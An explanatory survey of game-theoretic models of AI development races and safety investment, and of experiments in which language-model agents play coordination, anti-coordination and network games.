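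Π/B > N(N − 2)

and speed up if Π/B is smaller. With two developers, restraint is therefore always a complement near equal shares. With three, the prize must exceed 3 times B, with four 8 times and with five 15 times.

Two effects work against each other. When a rival slows, a developer's chance of winning, p, rises. As long as p is below one half, an extra month of speed then adds more to that chance than before. But the developer also has more to lose in a catastrophe. As a proportion of its expected value, the gain from an extra month of speed varies with

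Πp(1 − p)/(Πp + B)

In Gan's main scenario, N is 3 and Π is 3B, exactly on the boundary. The expression is about 0.33 when p is one third and hardly changes when p rises slightly, so the other two developers hardly respond if one slows down a little. If one almost stops, p rises to nearly one half for the other two, the expression falls to 0.30, and they slow down too.

In this scenario, three racing developers each devote half their computing power to research and reach the advanced AI in 18 months, with a 75% risk of catastrophe. A common rule that maximised their joint payoff would cut the research share to 0.06%, delay the advanced AI to 69 months and reduce the risk to 6%. If only one developer adopts that share, the other two cut theirs from 50% to 35%. Even with their cuts, the risk falls only to 57%, which is 27% of the reduction under the common rule.

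These numbers describe a scenario and are not forecasts. Gan takes the 75% risk at full speed from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and sets the strength of the contest so that racing developers choose a research share of 50%. If the risk at full speed is 25% instead, the common rule lowers it to about 4%, a reduction of 21 percentage points rather than 69.

An equilibrium is also not guaranteed. If safety research is half as productive as in the main scenario, Gan's numerical search finds no equilibrium in which all developers choose the same share. When Gan refits the model to a nine-month period, a developer whose rivals choose 50% does better by almost stopping or by going as fast as possible than by choosing a share in between. Its payoff is therefore not concave, so the existence proof for continuous actions does not apply.

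### Races in which developers respond to each other's progress

In Gan's model, each developer chooses one research share for the whole period, whereas *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) lets two firms change speed at any time. Disaster can occur when the more capable firm is ahead of a safety threshold, which advances at a steady rate. When the hazard is low, racing is an equilibrium and the firms cannot sustain lasting joint restraint. When it is intermediate, racing and pacing are both equilibria. When it is high, pacing is an equilibrium but racing is not.

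The two equilibria in the middle resemble those of a game of strategic complements, but they can arise for a different reason. Under the pacing strategy, when one firm moves ahead, the follower races to catch up. The prospect of this race can deter a firm from moving ahead, whether the firms' choices are strategic complements or substitutes at a single moment.

The firms may race even when both would prefer to pace. Suppose profits grow by 10% a year when both advance at full speed, safety advances at half that speed, and the hazard is constant above the threshold. Fudenberg and Koh's formulas then imply that both firms prefer pacing to racing if the annual hazard exceeds 5%, but racing can remain an equilibrium even then. Pacing is harder to sustain if a firm can hide its progress for a while, because it can build a larger lead before its rival responds.

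In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) ran a laboratory race in which 338 participants chose repeatedly between a safe action that moved them 1 step and an unsafe one that moved them 1.5 steps. The unsafe action also had a higher immediate payoff but raised the player's own risk of a setback. Participants were more likely to choose the unsafe action after their opponent had done so. In the fullest regression, the odds of choosing it were then about 1.8 times as high, with the other variables at their baseline.

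This pattern fits strategic complements, but retaliation or imitation would also produce it. Fernández Domingos and Han found it in an exploratory analysis, after the data had failed to support their preregistered hypotheses.

### What developers did in 2026

Two decisions by AI companies look like evidence of complements. In February 2026, Anthropic revised its policy on pausing development. Semafor (2026), in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, reported that the company had dropped a pledge to pause if its safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause without a significant lead over competitors. If competitors slow down, Anthropic's lead grows and the condition for a pause becomes easier to meet.

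A company can also gain a lead through better research or more computing power, without any change in its competitors' caution. Anthropic may think that a pause by a company without a lead does little good, because others would soon build the same systems. It may instead have wanted fewer commitments for commercial reasons and cited competition to justify this. A published condition does not show what the company would do if that condition were met.

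In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development and committed the company to embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a developer to assess its systems. The news agency ANI reported that OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, had pledged to match this commitment. If the two companies' safety investments are strategic complements, Anthropic's commitment would have made evaluators more attractive to OpenAI, for example because refusing them would look worse.

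But both companies may have responded to the same pressure. Fudenberg and Koh note that more than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter asking the US government to support work on tools for slowing development. They also cite critics who warn that government intervention could mainly protect established firms, which would give those firms a shared reason to support it. OpenAI might have accepted evaluators anyway, or made the pledge because a promise is easy to make. The pledge also concerns oversight, so it is weak evidence of whether one company's spending on safety research raises or lowers another's.

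Better evidence would come from a change that made safety work cheaper or more valuable for only one developer. If its rivals then did more of the same work, with their own costs and public pressure unchanged, that would suggest complements, and if they did less, it would suggest substitutes.

### What a policy does

Under strategic complements, a temporary policy can have a lasting effect if it moves the industry from one equilibrium to another. Suppose two developers face the gains in the earlier table and neither protects its own systems. A subsidy of 7 to one developer raises its gain from −6 to 1, so it becomes careful. Its rival now gains 10 from care and follows. The government can then end the subsidy, because the first developer also gains 10 as long as its rival is careful. Conversely, if one developer abandons care for long enough, the other may do so too.

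Under strategic substitutes, a policy aimed at one developer may only change who does the work. In the example of shared research, suppose developer 1 does the research and a regulator orders developer 2 to do it too. Developer 1 now loses 5 by continuing, so it stops, and the chance of disaster remains 20%. Ordering both to do the research would reduce that chance to 10% and lower their combined costs, including expected losses from disaster, from 55 to 50.

 

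Tsoy's model gives a similar result for a minimum standard on the provider. In the example where k_m is 10, raising the provider's data from 25 to 64 leaves each firm's total at 10, because firms offset the increase by contributing less themselves. The standard may still save money, since one provider's data serves every firm, but it makes products safer only if it pushes the provider's contribution above 10. A minimum above 10 for the firms' finished products raises the total. A standard that is too strict can lead firms to stop using the provider's model or the provider to leave the market.

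Developers can also offset a policy by changing another of their actions. Gan considers a rule that raises the share of computing power that every developer devotes to safety from 5% to 25%. Racing developers respond by moving all their remaining computing power into capability research, and the risk falls only from 75% to about 54%. For the same reason, Gan expects the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six technology companies signed in September 2026, not to slow the race. The accord provides for safety controls and audits but does not limit speed.

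*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) finds that cheaper computing power can raise or lower safety, depending on whether safety or performance improves faster with more computing power. If one developer cares much more about safety than the others, subsidising that developer can be better than subsidising a competitor, depending on how the developers' risks combine.

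## Experiments with AI agents in coordination and anti-coordination games

An AI agent built on a language model reads a description of its situation and replies with an action. Several such agents can therefore play a game, and researchers have begun to test whether they behave like the players in the theorems, who meet these conditions:

- Their payoffs are stable, so rewording the game doesn't change what they choose.
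- They play best responses.
- They decide separately, so one player can change its action while the others keep theirs.

Agents in an experiment may not end at a pure equilibrium for different reasons. The game may not have one, as in matching pennies. It may have one that the agents fail to reach, as when two rebels keep switching at the same time. Or the agents may settle on a profile from which one of them would gain by switching. Only the first reason depends on the game alone, so it can be checked from the payoffs without running any agents.

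### The same payoffs in other words

*Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) uses a game for two agents, Alice and Bob, who always receive the same payoff. Alice sees whether an animal is a cat or a dog, and Bob tries to guess which it is. Alice can signal to Bob by turning a light on or off, which doesn't affect their payoff. She can also remove a wall so that Bob sees the animal, which lowers their payoff by 5, or end the game for a payoff of 1. A correct guess earns 10, a wrong one loses 10, and Bob can decline to guess for 0.5.

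This game has several pure equilibria. In two of them, both agents take "light on" to mean the same animal, either cat or dog, and they earn 10. In another, Alice removes the wall, and Bob would decline to guess if it were still there. This equilibrium earns them only 5, but it requires no prior agreement about the light.

Agents from different companies often played strategies from different equilibria. In one game, Gemini 3 Pro as Alice turned the light on for a cat, and GPT-5.2 as Bob took it to mean a dog. In their written reasoning, both models described their own interpretation as the usual or natural one.

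Hayler and colleagues then changed the game's wording but kept the same payoffs. When the signals became a red and a blue light, GPT models removed the wall more often, while two smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B, removed it less often. Translating the game into German also changed some models' behavior. The payoffs determine which equilibria exist, but they aren't enough to predict what these agents will do.

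More capable models are not reliably better at this. With more reasoning, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 removed the wall more often, but GPT-5.6 Sol removed it far less often than the older GPT-5.2. A shared instruction to avoid arbitrary conventions led agents to remove the wall consistently, but in other games it kept them from building a useful convention during play.

Words can also help agents match. Thomas Schelling argued that people who cannot communicate often coordinate on a focal point, an option that stands out for reasons unrelated to payoffs. In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) tested more than 20 models on 28 multiple-choice questions from experiments with people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. They measured how likely two randomly chosen players were to give the same answer.

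Models agreed with each other more than people did when both were told simply to pick an answer. When told to coordinate, models remained competitive with people on the Amsterdam questions but did clearly worse on the Nottingham ones. Asking models for the option most culturally relevant to humans closed that gap, but more reasoning did not help. GPT-oss-120B often wrote a long justification and then chose the first option in a shuffled list, which fails if two agents see different orders.

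These results are more favourable than those of Hayler and colleagues, partly because the tasks differ. In the focal-point questions, both players choose from the same list and only have to match, whereas in the animal game they have to agree on what a signal means.

### Best responses and restraint

Whether agents play best responses depends heavily on the prompt. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (Yao, Chen and Zhang, 2026), agents running Gemini Pro bid for shares of a resource and set quantities in a market. In one version of the market, agent 1 earns q_1(15 − q_1 − q_2) and agent 2 earns q_2(15 − q_1 − q_2). The best response to a quantity q is (15 − q)/2, so the only equilibrium of a single round is for each agent to produce 5 and earn 25. If each produced 3.75, both would earn about 28.1.

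Agents instructed to maximise their payoff in the current round only played best responses and converged to the equilibrium. Agents instructed to maximise their total payoff over many rounds changed their actions slowly, and the result depended on where they started. When the prompt omitted the number of rounds, play became unstable.

In the bidding game, another prompt explained that lower bids would benefit everyone and told agents to match low bids and punish high ones. Two agents then settled on the bids with the highest joint payoff. This shows that agents can carry out such a strategy, but it is weak evidence that they would find it themselves.

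In the market, both agents started with a quantity of 5. Agent 1 cut its quantity to 4, agent 2 followed with 4, and by the fifth round both produced 3.75. The best response to 4 is 5.5, so agent 2 would have earned more in that round by producing more. Quantities in this market are strategic substitutes, but the agents treated them as complements by following a cut with a cut.

The agents each produced 3.75 for several rounds, although this is not an equilibrium of a single round. Either agent could have earned about 31.6 by switching to 5.625. Cooperation weakened near the end. One agent produced 4.5 in round 9, and in the final round an agent produced 5.25, the best response to 4.5. Players who know when the game ends and reason backwards from the last round would produce 5 in every round.

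Yao and colleagues describe this behaviour with a modified payoff. For two agents it is

V_i = u_i + θ·u_j − (γ/2)(q_i − q_j)²

where θ is the weight on the other agent's payoff and γ is the weight on keeping quantities equal. Differentiating V_i by both quantities gives γ − 1 − θ, so the modified game has strategic complements when γ exceeds 1 + θ and substitutes when it is smaller. If θ is 1 and γ is positive, the only equilibrium is 3.75 each. The cooperative outcome is then an equilibrium of a different game.

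But the weights change during play. In the fitted model, θ falls when the other agent overproduces and as the last round approaches, so the payoffs are not stable. The fit is also weak evidence of what drives the agents, because two weights that can change every round can reproduce almost any sequence of quantities.

Groups of more than two agents cooperated when they saw each other's quantities, but acted somewhat erratically when they saw only the total. Seeing the individual quantities should not have made a difference, because an agent's payoff depends only on its own quantity and the total. The existence results for games in which players respond to an aggregate assume that it makes none.

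### Identical copies

Companies often run many copies of one model, which makes it less reasonable to assume that the agents' decisions are separate. In an equilibrium, no player can do better by changing only its own action. But two agents that have the same information and follow the same deterministic rule always choose the same action, so neither ever changes its action alone.

If two copies of an agent each earn 1 by choosing the same action, they always reach an equilibrium because they act identically. If they each earn 1 by choosing different actions, the game still has two pure equilibria, but the copies can never reach either. Predicting the other agent does not help, because each copy makes the same prediction and responds to it in the same way.

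Randomness helps only partly. If each copy independently chooses action A with probability p, they differ with probability 2p(1 − p), which is at most ½. Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Scene*, prove that when N agents draw independently from one distribution over K options, the probability that all of them choose different options is at most

(1 − 1/K)(1 − 2/K) … (1 − (N − 1)/K)

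For two agents and eight options this is 7/8. They can all match with probability 1, but only if they do not randomise.

When four copies of an agent play the best-shot game on a square, there are two pure equilibria, and in each one a pair of opposite corners acts. But copies that know only that they have two neighbours will all act or all stay idle unless they randomize. If each acts independently with probability ½, they reach an equilibrium with probability 1/8, which is the highest chance any shared probability gives.

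Several things can separate the copies:

- Randomness over several rounds. Suppose nobody acts at first, and in each round every agent who would gain by switching does so with probability ½. The agents then reach an equilibrium in about 3.9 rounds on average.
- Names. If the agents are numbered around the square and share the rule that odd numbers act, they reach an equilibrium at once.
- Turns. The first agent to move acts, its neighbours then stay idle, and the agent opposite acts.
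- Positions, if they differ. In a row of three, the rule "act if you have only one neighbour" gives an equilibrium without names. On a square, every position is the same.

*Randomness is sometimes necessary for coordination* (2026) reports a proof that identical agents in a truly decentralised setting need randomness to obtain the best payoff in a game where they must act differently from one another.

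Different names help agents choose different actions only if the agents also share a rule for using the names. In an experiment by Yuan and colleagues, two copies of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B had to collect all eight targets within ten steps to succeed, without exchanging messages. In one version a target counted only if exactly one agent chose it, and in the other only if both did. In a test without randomness, the agents never succeeded when they had to choose different targets, even if one was called Leader and the other Follower, because those names don't determine which agent takes which target.

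In the main comparison, agents had such names and some randomness, and Yuan and colleagues varied how the prompt told them to reason:

| Reasoning | Success when agents must differ | Success when agents must match |
|---|---|---|
| Think about the scene, then act | 40.7% | 96.7% |
| Predict the other agent, then respond | 72.7% | 86.7% |
| Work out a division of labour from the scene and the names | 99.3% | 100% |

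Predictions were more than 90% accurate when the agents had to match but only about 30% when they had to differ. The last method, which Yuan and colleagues propose, works because its instructions specify when agents should make different choices and how to use their names to do it.

*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) drops the assumption that agents decide independently. Instead, an agent treats its own change of strategy as evidence that similar agents will make the same change. Exact copies who reason this way choose the strategy that is best when everyone uses it. They therefore cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, where each player does better by defecting but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. In the two-action game where players must choose different actions, the best they can do is each toss a coin, which succeeds half the time.

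Agents are exact copies only if they share the same underlying model, numerical precision, surrounding software and prompt. Telling an agent that its partner is a copy may not help, either. When Hayler and colleagues told GPT-5.2 this in the animal game, it removed the wall in about 5% of cases, compared with about 75% when it wasn't told. In the remaining cases, it always turned on the light, whichever animal it saw, so the light carried no information about the animal.

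### Scores for matching and differing

In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models in about 53,000 one-round games. Every agent was told that the others ran the same model, and the agents could not communicate with one another. Two models, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, were hosted by their developers. The other 11 were open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters.

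The two-player games had between two and ten actions. They included games of matching, games of differing, the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt. Let a be the joint payoff the agents achieved, N the joint payoff in the worst equilibrium in which both use the same strategy, O the best possible joint payoff and W the worst. The score is

(a − N)/(O − N) if a ≥ N
(a − N)/(N − W) if a < N

so 1 is the best possible outcome, 0 equals the baseline and −1 is the worst.

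The baseline is often low. If two players each earn 1 by matching on either of two actions, the baseline is the equilibrium in which both toss a coin and match half the time. Players who share any tendency to favor one action do better than that. A high score also does not show that the agents reached an equilibrium. Two agents who cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma score 1, although each would gain by defecting.

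Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 1 in five of the seven types of game. GPT-5.6 Luna scored between 0.86 and 1 in four types, including both matching and differing, and between 0.47 and 0.60 in the other three. Several open models had positive scores for matching but scored below −0.5 for differing, where they came close to always choosing the same action. Larger open models did not consistently do better than smaller ones.

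GPT-5.6 Luna's copies must have behaved differently from each other to get their score for differing. Two copies that draw from the same distribution in a symmetric game of differing can do no better than randomise evenly, which scores 0. The most likely cause is that one copy played as Player 1 and the other as Player 2, which is enough to lead them to different choices if both use the numbers in the same way. Sinishaw and colleagues do not test this, and their discussion assumes that the agents had no such numbers.

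Scores were lower when four to six agents played in two teams. With two actions, eight of the 11 open models scored below the baseline in matching, best-shot and congestion games, and no model beat the baseline in the best-shot game. With three actions, nearly all models scored below the baseline in nearly every type of game, and the best score for matching fell from 0.13 to below 0.

This decline may not apply to the strongest models, because Sinishaw and colleagues left both hosted models out of the team games to save money. The team games also had different rules from the two-player games, so the number of agents may not be the only cause of the decline.

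### Agents on networks

Grötschla, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *AgentsNet*, placed copies of a model on networks of 4, 8 or 16 agents. Each agent had a unique name and exchanged messages with its neighbours for several rounds before giving its answer. The tasks were joint, and a run counted as solved only if every agent's answer fitted. The table shows the share of runs solved by three of the models:

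| Task | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus: all choose the same value | 100% | 99% | 85% |
| Leader election: exactly one agent leads | 96% | 89% | 56% |
| Colouring: no two neighbours join the same group | 58% | 62% | 20% |
| Vertex cover: a minimal set of coordinators that touches every link | 40% | 73% | 7% |

Leader election requires one copy to differ from all the others, so the high scores show that names and messages can lead copies to act differently. The vertex cover task is equivalent to the best-shot game. If the coordinators form a minimal cover, no two of the other agents are linked, and every coordinator is linked to at least one of them. The other agents are therefore exactly the players who act in a best-shot equilibrium. Such an equilibrium exists on each of these networks, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed to reach one 60% of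 the time.

Transcripts suggest that agents failed partly because they sometimes agreed on a method too late to carry it out, or followed one without telling their neighbours. In separate tests of Gemini 2.0 Flash on larger networks, success fell steadily with size and was close to zero at 100 agents. All the models tested date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

*LoopBench* (Parsaee, Talebirad and colleagues, 2025) tested agents that could not send messages. Agents in rings of 3, 5 or 11 chose between two colours simultaneously in each of 15 rounds. Their shared goal was for as few neighbouring pairs as possible to share a colour. Each agent had an identification number and could see its neighbours' past colours. Because every ring had an odd number of agents, at least one neighbouring pair had to share a colour.

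An equilibrium can exist even when a perfect colouring does not. If each agent's payoff were the number of neighbours with the other colour, the agents would be a network of rebels, which always has an equilibrium. On the ring of 11, an equilibrium can have one, three or five pairs of neighbours with the same colour, so agents could reach an equilibrium and still miss the joint goal.

Parsaee and colleagues score each run from 0% (no improvement on the starting colours) to 100% (the best possible colouring throughout). OpenAI's o3 scored between 57.5% and 72.5%, while GPT-4.1 Nano scored below 5% on every ring because its agents kept switching at the same time. The o3 agents broke this pattern by waiting a round before switching. A simple random rule, in which each agent updates with probability 0.3, did better than o3 on all three rings, although o3 was less likely to make the colouring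 worse. In a few extra runs, GPT-5.1 agents used their identification numbers to decide who should switch.

In *NetworkGames* (Qiu, 2025), 50 agents with separate payoffs played a repeated prisoner's dilemma with their neighbours. A player earned 3 from a neighbour if both cooperated, 1 if both defected, 5 if only the neighbour cooperated and 0 if only the player did. Agents chose separately for each neighbour, so the network game was a collection of two-player games. In a single round, defecting always gives a higher payoff, so the only equilibrium on any network is for everyone to defect.

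The agents, which ran Llama 3.2 3B with assigned personalities, did not play that equilibrium. Over 20 rounds, both sides cooperated on 47.8% of links in a network where each agent had four neighbours, and on 36.7% in one with many random shortcuts. Over 100 rounds, the figures were 52.1% and 44.4%. Hiding each pair's past moves barely changed the results, even though players in a repeated game can sustain cooperation by rewarding it and punishing defection. Hiding what other neighbours had done lowered cooperation from about 45% to about 25%.

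Qiu attributes the difference between the networks to shortcuts that break up tight groups of cooperators, and reports the same pattern with 100 and 300 agents. The network measurements don't fit this explanation well, because neighbours of the same agent were linked to each other less often in the regular network (clustering of 0.09) than in the one with many shortcuts (0.14).

The assigned personalities had a larger effect. On a network with a few very well-connected agents, both sides cooperated on 43.8% of links when personalities were assigned at random. Giving the best-connected tenth of agents a considerate personality raised this to 67.5%, and giving them a commanding, goal-driven one lowered it to 28%, with the same payoffs in all three cases.
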